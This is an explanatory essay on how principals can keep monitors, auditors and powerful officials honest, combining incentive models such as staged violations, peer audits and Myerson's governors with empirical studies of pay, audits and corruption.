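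Later rewards have to depend on how surprising the report is. If one answer is already one report ahead, another report in its favour will settle the matter, so nobody will check it and the principal should pay nothing for it. A report for the other answer could earn the investigator 10 if that answer wins in the end and cost them 3 if it loses. With these amounts, the investigator does slightly better by checking than by guessing either answer. Strulovici shows that the principal can get as close to certainty as it likes by raising the rewards and penalties.

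Honest investigation is possible even if the evidence might run out, as long as the chance that another piece remains never falls below some fixed level, no matter how many pieces investigators have used. A principal can therefore make monitors more honest by preserving evidence, for example by storing extra samples or keeping a record that anyone can re-examine.

Repeated checks are useful only if the original evidence is sound. Laboratories can copy DNA and test it many times, but the DNA they store may not have come from the crime scene. For fifteen years police in Germany, Austria and France looked for a suspected serial killer whose DNA had turned up at 40 crime scenes. The DNA belonged to a woman who worked in the factory that made their cotton swabs, so testing the same samples again would have repeated the mistake.

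Two laboratories could instead test both blood samples at the same time and be rewarded if their results match. That removes the last laboratory's advantage, much as sending two inspectors to the plant does. However, the laboratories could agree to always report a negative result. Testing both samples at once would also leave the athlete without a second sample for an appeal. Finally, an authority has to collect the reports and pay the rewards, and if it wants a particular result, it can tell the laboratories what to report.

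A belief that some monitors are ethical also helps. Suppose the first laboratory thinks there is a 5% chance that the second will test its sample and report truthfully. A positive and a negative result are equally likely, and a test costs 1. If the second laboratory is honest, testing rather than guessing raises the first's chance of matching its report from 50% to 100%. A reward of 40 for a match is then enough, since 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1. If the second laboratory were certain to be honest, a reward of 2 would be enough. An honest laboratory that nobody trusts has no such effect. In Strulovici's model, Hurwicz's intervenors therefore have a second function, because the belief that they exist can keep selfish monitors honest too.

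### Testing the monitor with staged violations

The second blood laboratory can lie because nobody else knows what the sample contains. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) considers a principal that sometimes knows the right answer in advance because it arranged the violation itself.

A 2010 draft of the article begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who employs Bob to compare the cash in the till with the day's bills. If Ann pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays a flat wage, he has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those days she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other days only if he does not. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

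At the plant, suppose the principal secretly stages a violation on 10% of visits and that a proper inspection takes effort worth 1. The inspector earns 11 for reporting a staged violation and 1.2 for a clean report when there was nothing to find. Any other report earns nothing. If owners obey the rule, the inspector can expect:

| Inspector's choice | Pay if nothing staged | Pay if violation staged | Average, less effort |
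|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and tell the truth | 1.2 | 11 | 1.18 |
| Always report a clean plant | 1.2 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Always report a violation | 0 | 11 | 1.10 |

The inspector does best by inspecting and telling the truth. The principal can stage fewer violations if it pays more for finding each one, but the payment soon becomes large. If only 1% of visits contain a staged violation, the payment has to be above 100. Rahman acknowledges that his general results can require payments with no upper limit, which a real principal could not make.

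Many organisations use similar tests. America's airport security agency projects images of bombs onto its baggage inspectors' screens and sends people through with hidden weapons. Government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test patrols. In New York, internal investigators dropped wallets containing marked money near police officers to see whether the officers would hand in the wallets with all the cash. The investigators also sent honest officers to join corrupt groups, so that no officer could be sure which colleagues would keep quiet.

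Rahman argues that testing the monitor does not require an endless series of further tests, because the principal needs to discourage only cheating that affects the monitor's reports. If no test can detect a shortcut, it must produce the same reports as a proper inspection, whatever the watched party does. It therefore exposes violations just as well, and the principal can let the monitor use it. The monitor might find another shortcut within that one, but this cannot continue forever because the number of possible actions is finite.

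Collusion is a serious weakness. In Rahman's main example, the principal secretly asks a worker to shirk now and then, and the monitor has to find out whether the worker did. But the worker knows the answer and could tell the monitor, and then neither would need to make any effort. Rahman shows how to change the payments so that the worker won't give the answer away for free, but with only one worker he finds no way to stop the monitor from buying it. He says that adding a second worker makes collusion-proof payments possible.

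Staged violations are much better at making inspectors look than at stopping bribes. An inspector who finds a real violation cannot tell whether the principal staged it, and under the payments above will report it if there is at least a 10% chance that it is a test. But if the owner convinces the inspector that the violation is real, the inspector earns 1.2 for a clean report and nothing for reporting the violation, and so will hide it even without a bribe. To prevent this, the principal would also have to reward reports of real violations by enough to outbid the owner, which again requires a reward of 80.

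The principal must also keep its word, but Ann could avoid paying Bob's wage by lying about whether she had taken the money. Rahman describes an arrangement with two workers in which all payments are between the workers and the monitor, so the principal gains nothing by lying. Strulovici objects that the principal and the people it tests could still collude, and considers the method best suited to frequent tasks in which faking a violation does little harm.

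### Peers who audit one another

Rahman relies on a principal who can promise to pay. Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, do without one by having group members audit each other in a circle, as Hurwicz suggested. Each member first chooses whether to do what the group agreed. A round of audits may follow, in which each member checks a neighbour and punishes them if they appear to have broken the agreement. In later rounds, members check whether their neighbours carried out the previous audit. Nobody knows which round will be the last, so anyone who skips an audit risks punishment in the next one.

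In an invented example, a member gains 20 by breaking the agreement, an audit costs the auditor 10, and a punishment costs the person punished 100. Someone who is audited looks guilty 10% of the time if they behaved properly and 60% of the time if they did not. Misconduct therefore raises the risk of punishment by half the chance of an audit.

To deter a gain of 20, the first audit must take place with probability 0.4, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20. To deter members from skipping an audit to save its cost of 10, each audit must be followed by another with probability 0.2, because 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10. On average there is half a round of audits. Each round costs a member 20, half for the audit and half for the risk of undeserved punishment, so the scheme costs each member 10. The scheme is worth having if each member gains more than 10 from keeping the agreement.

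In Levine and Modica's model, the same punishment of 100 works in every round, whereas Strulovici's rewards and penalties have to grow. The punishment can stay constant because auditors receive no rewards that could tempt them to invent violations, and because the model leaves out private deals in which they are bribed to stay silent. If they could take bribes, a member who looked guilty would pay up to 100 to avoid punishment. An auditor who accepted the money would face only a 20% chance of another audit, so the expected punishment would be 20 even if that audit always exposed the bribe.

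Levine and Modica do consider a deal among the whole group to cancel the audits. Once members have decided whether to keep the original agreement, the audits can't change what they did and only cost them money. If meeting were free, they would cancel the audits, and anyone who foresaw this would ignore the agreement from the start. In the example, the scheme survives only if a meeting to call it off would cost each member at least 10. Levine and Modica suggest that a group might deliberately make meetings difficult, for example by having everyone smash their phones after the first one.

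Peer discipline can also support bad agreements. Levine and Modica's examples include lobbies and criminal gangs, and a corrupt police unit could use the same method to punish officers who refuse bribes. The model shows how a group can enforce its rules on selfish members, but the principal still has to make sure the group wants to enforce the right rules. A later paper, *The whip and the Bible* (2021), adds members who feel bad about failing in their duty to the group, which is closer to how real professions work.

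### Specialists who depend on the community

Most societies leave punishment to specialists such as the police. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, ask why these enforcers would carry out punishments that are a burden to them. In their model, ordinary people can respond to a cheat by withdrawing cooperation, or leave it to an enforcer to punish the cheat directly. People can also withdraw cooperation from an enforcer who fails to act.

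If enforcers can punish effectively, it is best for them alone to punish ordinary cheats and for the community to discipline the enforcers. Suppose the community's future cooperation is worth 100 to an enforcer. The enforcer will then accept a loss of up to 100 to punish a cheat and keep that cooperation. If people also reacted to ordinary cheating by cooperating half as much with everyone, the enforcer would have only 50 to lose, and so would accept a loss of only up to 50. If enforcers are ineffective, it is better for the community to punish cheats itself.

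This gives enforcers a stake that no single superior controls. Like any other stake, it fails if the bribe is large enough. The community also has to find out that the enforcer failed to act, which is difficult if the only witnesses are the enforcer and the cheat.

### A later check that nobody can buy

The positive results all assume that a monitor who lies may later face a check that depends on the truth and that the monitor cannot buy off or prevent. When evidence is reproducible, another investigator can repeat the measurement. Rahman's principal already knows what it staged, and in the peer group there is always a chance of another audit. This check is missing in Strulovici's negative results, where either each monitor can sell silence to the previous one or the evidence runs out.

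The positive results fail in the same way. If the owner can tell the inspector which violations are staged, the inspector doesn't need to look, and if a peer group can meet for free, it will cancel its audits. Selfish monitors can therefore keep one another honest only if someone else, or some physical fact, protects the later check from them.

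## What if an official can gain more from betrayal than any penalty can take away?

Audits, repeated tests and peer reviews all come after the misconduct, when some officials can no longer be punished. A general can overthrow the government that employs him, and a treasurer can flee abroad with the money. Neither needs to bribe a monitor or hide anything, so a higher chance of detection does not deter them. They will stay loyal only if they would lose more from betrayal than they would gain, and in a powerful office the gain may be more than any candidate owns.

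### The limit on penalties

Even offenders who stay within reach of the courts can lose only what they have. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it cannot lose more than $100 million.

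Limited wealth also makes people less careful. Suppose an accident would do 100 of damage, and a precaution that takes effort worth 4 would reduce its probability from 10% to 5%. The precaution is worthwhile because it prevents 5 of damage on average. But if people must pay for any accident they cause, they can lose only what they own, so only those with assets of at least 80 will take the precaution (0.05 × 80 = 4).

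Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes owners pay only if they were careless. In the example, taking the precaution would remove the whole 10% risk of having to pay, so assets of 40 would be enough. The rule works only if a court can find out how careful the owner was. A ruler who cannot observe a distant governor's behaviour has to penalise bad results instead, which requires the governor to have more to lose.

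One remedy is to admit only people with enough assets for a penalty to deter them. Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that asset requirements can improve decisions about risk but may also exclude people who ought to take part. For high office, such a requirement would reserve the most powerful posts for the rich.

### A governor who might rebel

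Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, asks how a ruler can control governors whose possible gain from rebellion exceeds their wealth. At any time a governor can govern well, misbehave in secret or openly rebel. The ruler cannot see misbehaviour, but he can see crises in the province, which happen more often when the governor misbehaves. Both sides are risk-neutral. The model has seven quantities, shown here with invented values:

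| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | crises per year if the governor behaves | 0.1 |
| β | crises per year if the governor misbehaves | 0.3 |
| γ | governor's hidden gain per year from misbehaving | 2 |
| D | what a rebellion is worth to the governor | 50 |
| A | wealth of a candidate for the post | 20 |
| H | largest debt that governors trust the ruler to pay | 80 |
| δ | yearly discount rate | 0.05 |

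The ruler controls the governor through her credit, U, which is the present value of all the rewards she can expect from him. A year of misbehaviour brings her 2 and causes 0.2 additional crises on average. If every crisis reduces her credit by τ, she has no reason to misbehave when

(β − α)τ ≥ γ, that is, τ ≥ γ/(β − α) = 2/0.2 = 10

The governor learns of a crisis shortly before the ruler does, so she has time to rebel. To prevent that, she must still expect at least 50 after losing 10. Her credit before a crisis can therefore never be less than

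D + τ = 50 + 10 = 60

A candidate can pay only 20 for the post, so each appointment costs the ruler 60 − 20 = 40. The official's deposit covers a third of the stake, whereas in Becker and Stigler's scheme it covers all of it.

If a crisis occurs when the governor has a credit of 65, the penalty should reduce it to 55, but she cannot safely stay in office with less than 60. Myerson's solution is to call her to the ruler's court, where she cannot rebel, and decide her future partly by chance. The ruler reinstates her with a credit of 60 with probability

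(U − τ)/(D + τ) = 55/60

or about 92%, and otherwise dismisses her with nothing. On average she keeps 55, so the crisis costs her exactly 10.

The outcome has to be uncertain. If the governor knew that the ruler would dismiss her, she would rebel as soon as she heard of the crisis. If she knew that he would reinstate her at 60, she would lose only 5 in the crisis, which is too little to stop her from misbehaving.

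### Why rewards come late and officials stay

A new governor receives promises instead of money. Between crises her credit grows each year by δU + ατ, which is 3 + 1 = 4 when her credit is 60. The first part is interest, and the second makes up for the crises that happen even under a good governor. If there is no crisis, her credit reaches the limit of 80 after about four and a half years. Only then does the ruler start to pay her, at a rate of

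δH + ατ = 4 + 1 = 5 a year

The next crisis reduces her credit to 70, and the payments stop until it has recovered, which takes about two years.

Deferring rewards saves the ruler money because it makes dismissals rarer. Each dismissal obliges him to promise 60 to a newcomer who can pay only 20, and governors risk dismissal only while their credit is below D + 2τ, or 70. If governors trusted the ruler with only 60, their credit would never reach 70, and they would face a one-in-six chance of dismissal at every crisis. Filling the post would then cost the ruler about 53 in present value, including future replacements. If they trusted him with up to 80, the cost would be about 41 by the model's formulas.

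The same policy makes long-serving governors hard to remove. At the limit of 80, a governor faces a trial only after at least three crises in quick succession. If the limit were 120, it would take at least seven, and the ruler would end up paying her 7 a year. Raising the limit would save him very little when he made the appointment, since the cost can never fall below 40. Myerson finds that high officials can in the long run become an entrenched aristocracy with low turnover and large claims on the ruler. *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (2023) reaches a related result for elected politicians. If they find effort burdensome enough, or care little enough about the future, the incentives that are best for voters must change over a politician's career.

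*Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (Myerson 2024) uses the same reasoning to explain two common practices. Rulers tend to promote lower officials to high office because they already owe them something. In the example, an official with a credit of 40 needs only another 20 to become a governor, while an outsider costs 40. Rulers can also defer part of the reward beyond retirement by giving officials' children priority for good posts. An elite that began as a way to save money on incentives can then become hereditary.

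Myerson also finds that when corruption does little damage, it can be efficient to forgive losses by governors whose credit is low. The ruler then puts up with some misbehaviour to avoid paying for a replacement.

### The temptation to resell the office

After a trial, the ruler owes 60 to whoever holds the post. A new governor would also pay him 20, so the ruler always gains by dismissing the old one, whatever the agreed odds of dismissal.

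He could gain even more by replacing governors without waiting for a crisis. Replacing one to whom he owes 80 would cut his debt by 20 and bring in another 20 from the newcomer. As Myerson notes, he may be tempted to invent misconduct, like a firm that holds a worker's bond, but no superior can punish him for it.

Governors who expect to be cheated will not value the ruler's promises at 60, so each will rebel for 50. The ruler therefore benefits if someone can stop him from cheating. Myerson argues that only the other high officials can do this, because the ruler depends on them and they would misbehave or rebel if they stopped trusting him. So a ruler needs a court or council where officials can see how he treats each of them. If he has ten governors and owes each 80, cheating one in secret gains him 40. If he does it in front of the other nine, they may no longer trust him to pay even 60,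 and he could lose all their provinces.

The court has to check that the ruler kept to the agreed odds, which is difficult because each trial has only one outcome. A dismissal that should happen once in twelve trials looks the same as one the ruler decided on in advance. The officials must either see how he reaches the decision, for example by watching the lots being drawn, or judge him on many cases.

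### Why a ruler may want a court that can depose him

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers an earlier stage, when a leader needs supporters to win power. The leader promises to reward them after the victory, but by then he no longer needs most of them.

In Myerson's numerical example, a ruler collects 90 a year, and a challenger appears every five years on average. Each captain who fights for the ruler bears a cost of 5. If the ruler has n captains and the challenger has m, the ruler wins with probability

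p = n^1.5/(n^1.5 + m^1.5)

In equilibrium each side has 30 captains, so each wins half the time. The ruler must pay each captain 2.5 a year, a total of 75, which leaves 15 for himself.

Once he has won, keeping his promises is worth 15/(0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 100 to him. The denominator adds the discount rate to the yearly rate at which he can expect to lose power. If he took all 90 for himself, and his captains responded only by refusing to fight the next challenger, that would be worth 90/(0.05 + 0.2) = 360. So he would break his promises, and the captains, foreseeing this, would not support him to begin with.

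Myerson calls a court weak if its members can only refuse to fight for the ruler next time, and strong if they can depose him immediately. With a strong court, the ruler gains nothing by cheating a captain, so he prefers the 100. This makes his promises credible, and he can recruit all 30 captains. A leader with a weak court cannot credibly recruit anyone if rivals have more than about 16 captains. An absolute ruler, whose captains do not communicate with one another, cannot do so if rivals have more than about 12.

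Communication among the captains is therefore important. Captains who never meet may not know that the ruler has cheated one of them. If they meet regularly at court, they can take even an unexplained absence as a warning, so a ruler who wants to cheat them has good reason to keep them apart.

Some rulers have abused their own courts without losing power. Myerson discusses Stalin and Ivan the Terrible, who kept their followers too suspicious of one another to act together. He regards such tyrannies as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged their leader and would not otherwise have joined him. But people often misjudge leaders, and the mechanism in the model would do little to protect supporters who have already done so.

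A court also protects only people its members care about. If the ruler cheats an outsider, his officials may see no threat to themselves. Myerson (2021), in *Local agency costs of political centralization*, describes the opposite temptation, which is to keep an official the ruler should dismiss. Suppose a local official takes 30 from the budget for roads and gives 10 of it to the ruler. Even if all the residents report the theft, the ruler gains by ignoring them. Myerson concludes that residents need some power of their own to punish an official who serves them badly, even when he serves the ruler well.

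### When the ruler cannot promise enough

The scheme fails if governors trust the ruler with less than D + τ. In the example, if H is 55, the ruler can offer a governor enough to prevent a rebellion, but a crisis can cost her at most 5 before she prefers to rebel, and that penalty is too small to deter misbehaviour. If H is below 50, the ruler cannot prevent a rebellion either.

Better monitoring helps only a little. If misbehaviour caused 0.5 crises a year instead of 0.3, τ would fall to 5 and the minimum credit to 55. But even perfect information about hidden misbehaviour could not bring the minimum below 50, because rebellion is done openly. Richer candidates would make the post cheaper to fill, but a candidate who paid the full 60 would still have to trust the ruler to return it.

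A ruler may be unable to make believable promises because everyone expects his policy to change. In *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010) study this problem in new democracies that inherit a strong army. Soldiers know that the government will cut their privileges as soon as it can, so they do not believe promises of future pay. The government can offer them only immediate concessions, which may not be enough to prevent a coup. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a foreign threat can make democracy more secure, because the government will still need the army later, which gives it a reason to keep its promises.

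A ruler who cannot raise H may decide not to appoint anyone. In a model that the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes, an agent may later become the ruler, and in one case the ruler finds no agent worth recruiting to a stable relationship. The historical example is Idi Amin, who ruled Uganda for eight years without a regular right-hand man. A ruler who needs distant provinces governed can only make betrayal less rewarding, divide the power to betray, or find people who would not use that power.

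### Making betrayal less rewarding

Reducing D lowers the debt the ruler has to promise and the trust he needs. If a rebellion were worth only 20, the minimum credit would be 30 and the net cost of an appointment would be 10.

The problem is easiest to solve when the gain is money. In Myerson's model of local government, an official can steal the whole budget and flee, so the job must be worth at least as much to the official as the budget. If the budget is 100 and the official values money a year from now at 95% of the same amount today, this requires a salary of 5 a year. If the official received the budget in four equal instalments, they could steal only 25 at a time, and a salary of about 1.3 a year would be enough.

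Governments face a harder choice with armies, because an army that can defend a state can also be used against it. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson, 2010) studies governments that consider this risk when deciding how strong an army to build. Costa Rica disbanded its army altogether in 1949. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast its stable democracy with Guatemala and El Salvador, where armies created by the elite to repress the poor eventually seized power. But Costa Rica had already avoided the predatory military strongmen of nineteenth-century Latin America, so abolishing the army may not be the only reason for the difference.

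The value of a rebellion also depends on what the rebels can seize. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, natural resources make coups against democracies more likely because soldiers who take power can keep the income from them. By contrast, *Democracy and Coups*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, argues that the post-industrial economies of advanced democracies are hard for soldiers to loot.

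A governor can rebel more easily if people have grown used to obeying her personally. Myerson gives this as the reason many rulers regularly moved their governors from province to province. But a governor who will soon leave has little interest in the province's long-term development, so these governors had to share power with local landowners, who stayed and protected investment.

### Dividing power and choosing loyal people

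A ruler can divide an office so that nobody can rebel alone. Suppose three officials would have to act together and share the gain of 50 equally. Each would get about 17, less than the 20 that each can deposit, so the deposits alone would outweigh the gain even if the three could collude. The ruler would still have to deter hidden corruption, and the officials would still have to trust him with their deposits.

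Spain divided power in its American empire. Colonial towns could appeal against a governor's decisions to a regional court called an *audiencia*, whose judges exercised their powers as a group. Myerson suggests that the judges were less likely to abuse these powers, despite being so far from Spain, because they could watch one another closely. But a group may be slow to act in an emergency, which is often when a ruler most needs a governor.

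Spain also chose most of its senior colonial officials from prominent Spanish families. Myerson cites the view that these officials were less tempted to be disloyal because their families had deep roots in Spain. A ruler who chooses officials for their family ties does not have to judge their character, but excludes anyone without those ties.

Selecting officials for character would be cheaper than rewarding them if it were reliable, because an official who would never rebel does not have to be bought. But, as with Hurwicz's intervenors, the ruler cannot easily tell which candidates are sincere. If a rebellion would cost the ruler 1,000 and one in twenty of the officials he selects rebels, he loses an average of 50 per appointment, more than the 40 he would spend on deferred rewards. Where betrayal could do great damage, selection therefore works better alongside limits on power than in place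 of them.

### The cost of a privileged elite

Myerson accepts that his theory implies a well-rewarded ruling group. He cites the sociologist Robert Michels, who found one even in socialist parties. Officials with valuable privileges have a strong motive to defend the institution that provides them, including against reforms that most people want.

Captains may also prefer to keep their group small. In the example with 30 captains, the ruler decides how many to recruit and pays each only as much as necessary, which is 2.5 a year. If the captains instead shared the income of 90 equally, they would limit their number to 18, because every new member would reduce the others' shares. Each would then receive 5 a year. However, Myerson points out that such an oligarchy is weaker than a monarchy when a challenger arrives.

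The theory also assumes that the ruler knows D. If a rebellion might be worth 100 instead of 50, the ruler has to promise at least 110 to be safe, which won't work if governors don't believe promises above 80. The value of rebelling may also rise over time as a governor gains followers or the province becomes richer. A ruler who is uncertain about D should therefore put more effort into limiting what a governor can seize than into calculating the right reward.

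*The Agency Problem of Empire* tests whether Britain controlled its colonial governors through an efficiency wage, meaning pay high enough that they would behave well to keep their posts. It uses data on governors' salaries between 1864 and 1911 and on the spread of the telegraph. It finds that Britain mainly used a form of residual claim, in which an official keeps what is left after other claims have been met. This evidence covers how one empire paid its officials, and does not show what would have happened if a governor had been able to rebel.

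## Do higher pay, audits and monitoring reduce corruption in practice?

Becker and Stigler's formula implies that higher pay does little to reduce corruption where nobody checks, and that even regular checks do little if officials lose nothing when caught. Economists have tested these predictions on hospital purchasing staff, traffic police, tax collectors, village road builders, mayors and pollution auditors.

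### Measuring what people hide

Much of the early research on corruption relied on people's perceptions of it, which can be misleading. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) compared villagers' suspicions about road projects in Indonesia with what the roads contained. Villagers were more suspicious where builders had overcharged for materials, but their suspicions bore almost no relation to how much material or labour was missing. Yet builders hardly ever inflated prices, and almost all the missing money had disappeared through overstated quantities.

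Olken measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with an estimate of what the road had really cost. To make the estimate, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to measure the sand, rock and gravel, asked suppliers for local prices, and interviewed workers about their wages. Some sand always blows off the truck, so his team built four short test roads to find out how much material honest builders lose. On average, about 24% of reported spending was missing.

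Other researchers have measured corruption using the price a hospital pays for a standard product, a truck driver's record of payments, or a second reading of a factory's emissions. Each measure covers only some kinds of corruption, so a study of prices would have found almost no corruption in Olken's villages.

### Comparing pay across countries

*Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (Van Rijckeghem and Weder, 1997; later version published in 2001 as *Bureaucratic corruption and the rate of temptation*) compared civil service pay and corruption across developing countries to test two theories of why pay might matter. In the shirking model, which uses the same reasoning as Becker and Stigler, an ordinary pay rise has little effect because the available bribes may be many times an official's salary, and the rise adds too little to what the official would lose if caught. In the fair-wage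 model, officials take bribes to bring their income up to a level they consider fair. An official who earns 60 and thinks 100 is fair takes 40 in bribes. A raise to 90 would reduce that to 10, even if nobody checked.

Countries that paid their civil servants better had less corruption, but the tests could not show which model was right. The correlation may exist because corruption leads to low pay, rather than because higher pay reduces corruption. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, notes in its summary of the 1997 paper that corrupt countries tend to have weak budgets. Their governments may also believe that officials already earn enough from bribes, which is the reasoning behind Besley and McLaren's capitulation wage.

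*Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, cites some later comparisons that associate higher pay with less corruption and others that found no significant effect. *Money matters* adds that the most-cited studies use decades-old data, cover few countries, or measure mainly the pay of senior officials. Cross-country evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether raising salaries at a particular agency would reduce corruption.

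### Pay with and without detection

In 1996 and 1997, the city of Buenos Aires cracked down on corruption in its public hospitals. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, tracked the prices that hospitals paid for basic supplies of uniform quality. A buyer who takes kickbacks from a supplier will accept a higher price, so falling prices suggest less corruption. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months. During that phase, when officials could expect the most auditing, higher wages made no difference to prices. Later, when auditing was intermediate, higher wages were associated with lower prices.

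Becker and Stigler's formula can produce this pattern. Suppose a buyer is offered a bribe worth 60 and would keep it even if caught. Being caught would mean losing a stake of 100 for a poorly paid buyer and 300 for a well-paid one.

| Chance of detection | Expected loss, stake of 100 | Expected loss, stake of 300 | Who refuses the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 15 | nobody |
| 0.30 | 30 | 90 | only the well-paid buyer |
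| 0.80 | 80 | 240 | both |

Pay makes a difference only in the middle row. The well-paid and the poorly paid buyer both take the bribe when audits are rare and refuse it when audits are very likely.

The Buenos Aires study supports the formula, but it covers a single crackdown, and nobody assigned wages at random. The city also began sharing price information, so hospitals may have paid less partly because honest buyers learned what others were paying.

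In 2010 Ghana's government doubled police salaries, partly to reduce bribery on the roads, and left other officials' salaries unchanged. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, by Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, measured the effect using data on bribes paid during truck trips in West Africa. According to *The wages of sin* (2016), a press report on the study, the data covered about 2,100 long-haul trips in Ghana and neighbouring Burkina Faso. Drivers whose papers were in order recorded each stop and each payment to police and customs officials. The study used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in the group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in unaffected groups.

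Corruption got worse, as police put more effort into collecting bribes, took larger bribes and collected more from drivers in total. *Can raising salaries reduce police corruption in Ghana?*, a project summary from the International Growth Centre, reports a 19% increase in effort. The increases also held up under alternative statistical specifications, according to the two economists' summary for a 2018 World Bank seminar.

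Neither theory of pay predicts this result. The shirking model predicts almost no change if officers were very unlikely to lose their jobs over a bribe, and the fair-wage model predicts fewer bribes. Officers may have raised their idea of a fair income, or their superiors may have demanded a larger share of what they collected, but drivers' records cannot show whether either happened. The method also assumes that, without the raise, police bribes would have followed the same trend as payments to the comparison groups. Even so, the study is strong evidence against relying on pay alone, because the raise was very large and the measured effect went in the wrong direction.

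The payments are also closer to extortion than to bribery, because the drivers' papers were in order. In a World Bank blog post, Opoku-Agyemang explains that officials take advantage of drivers' constant hurry. An officer can therefore demand money by delaying a truck, even without evidence against its driver.

### Paying tax collectors by results

Becker and Stigler's more radical proposal was to let enforcers keep the fines they collect. In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016) tested a milder version with property tax in Punjab, Pakistan. They randomly assigned 218 of the province's 482 tax districts to one of three bonus schemes for two years. In these districts, teams of three officials earned bonuses averaging 30% of the revenue they collected above a benchmark based on past revenue. Many officials at least doubled their salaries.

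Revenue rose by about 9%, growing 46% faster than in the other districts. The simplest scheme, which rewarded revenue alone, raised the most. A second scheme adjusted the bonus for taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments, and a third let supervisors use their own judgement. Both raised less money and brought little or no other improvement.

Bribes also rose. In a survey of more than 16,000 taxpayers and their properties, most taxpayers in the bonus districts reported no change in their tax. But taxpayers in these districts put the going rate for a bribe on a property like theirs about $6 (about 32%) higher than taxpayers elsewhere did, and said bribes were more frequent.

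Khan and colleagues explain this with the same bargaining logic as in the plant example. Suppose an official can save an owner 100 in tax, and the two split the gain equally. With no bonus, the bribe is 50. With a bonus of 30% of the tax, the official would lose 30 by hiding the liability, so the bribe rises to 65, halfway between 30 and 100. The bonus ends collusion only if hiding the liability is also risky. If the risk costs the two of them 75 in total, a deal gains them 25 without the bonus. That is less than the 30 the official would give up with the bonus, so the bonus prevents the deal.

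Most of the extra revenue came from a small number of properties that officials reassessed at their true value. These tended to be commercial and more valuable than average, and their owners paid much more tax without reporting higher bribes. The reform met the government's goal of collecting more revenue, but for most taxpayers the only change was that the price of a bribe rose. The bribe figures are less certain than the revenue figures because they rely on taxpayers' reports of the going rate, while the researchers checked the revenue figures against bank records.

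### How much do audits deter?

Audits may fail if the auditors take bribes too. In Olken's experiment, 608 villages in Java were each about to build a road with a government grant, typically of about $8,800. The government normally audited about 4% of these projects. Olken chose some of the villages at random, and the government told them before construction that it would certainly audit their projects. The auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting.

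The threat of an audit reduced the share of road spending that went missing from 27.7% to 19.2%, a fall of almost a third. When Olken compared only villages from the same district with similar experience of the programme, the reduction was 4.8 percentage points and no longer statistically significant. When he included smaller works such as drains and retaining walls, however, it was about 9 points in every comparison. The result does not depend on the auditors' honesty, because engineers took the measurements independently of the auditors and before the final audits.

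Almost a fifth of the money was still missing even though an audit was certain. Olken attributes this to the fact that an audit does not always lead to a penalty. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly poor record-keeping, such as missing receipts or an informal tender. They had enough evidence to prosecute in very few cases, if any, so the chance of losing the stake remained well below one. The audits had their largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, and reduced missing spending there to an estimated 6%.

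The audits were still worth their cost, since each cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken points out that a lower audit rate might have achieved most of the effect for less money.

Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller has used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spend one or two weeks checking how each one has used federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with municipalities that had been audited before. Both groups had the same chance of being drawn, so the comparison isolates the effect of the earlier audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities that had been audited before.

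Avis and colleagues argue that mayors did not know how many audits were still to come, and that being audited made them take the threat more seriously. If mayors had known the true risk all along, a past audit should have affected corruption only by changing who was in office. In places with local media, auditing one more neighbouring municipality also reduced corruption by 7.5%, probably because mayors heard about the audit.

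A past audit also increased the chance of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%. Avis and colleagues use a model to separate the influence of voters from that of the courts, and attribute 72% of the reduction in corruption to fear of legal consequences. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that Hurwicz relied too much on voters as the last guardians. In Brazil, audits seem to have worked mainly because prosecutors and police could act on the findings.

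Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, in which the comptroller told 120 Brazilian municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. In Java, raising the audit risk by 96 points reduced missing money by 30%. The two studies measured different outcomes, but the results fit Olken's suggestion that moderate audit rates may achieve most of the benefit.

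### Can the public do the auditors' job?

Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the projects themselves. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which project officials accounted for the money. In others, each invitation came with an anonymous comment form. Attendance rose by about 40% in villages that received only invitations, but neither method had a significant effect on total missing spending.

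The invitations did reduce theft of wages. Officials often stole wages by recording unpaid volunteers as paid workers, so the volunteers had a personal reason to object. Missing materials harmed everyone a little, so nobody in particular had a reason to complain. The comment forms seem to have reduced theft when schools distributed them but not when neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads gave them to people who would comment favourably.

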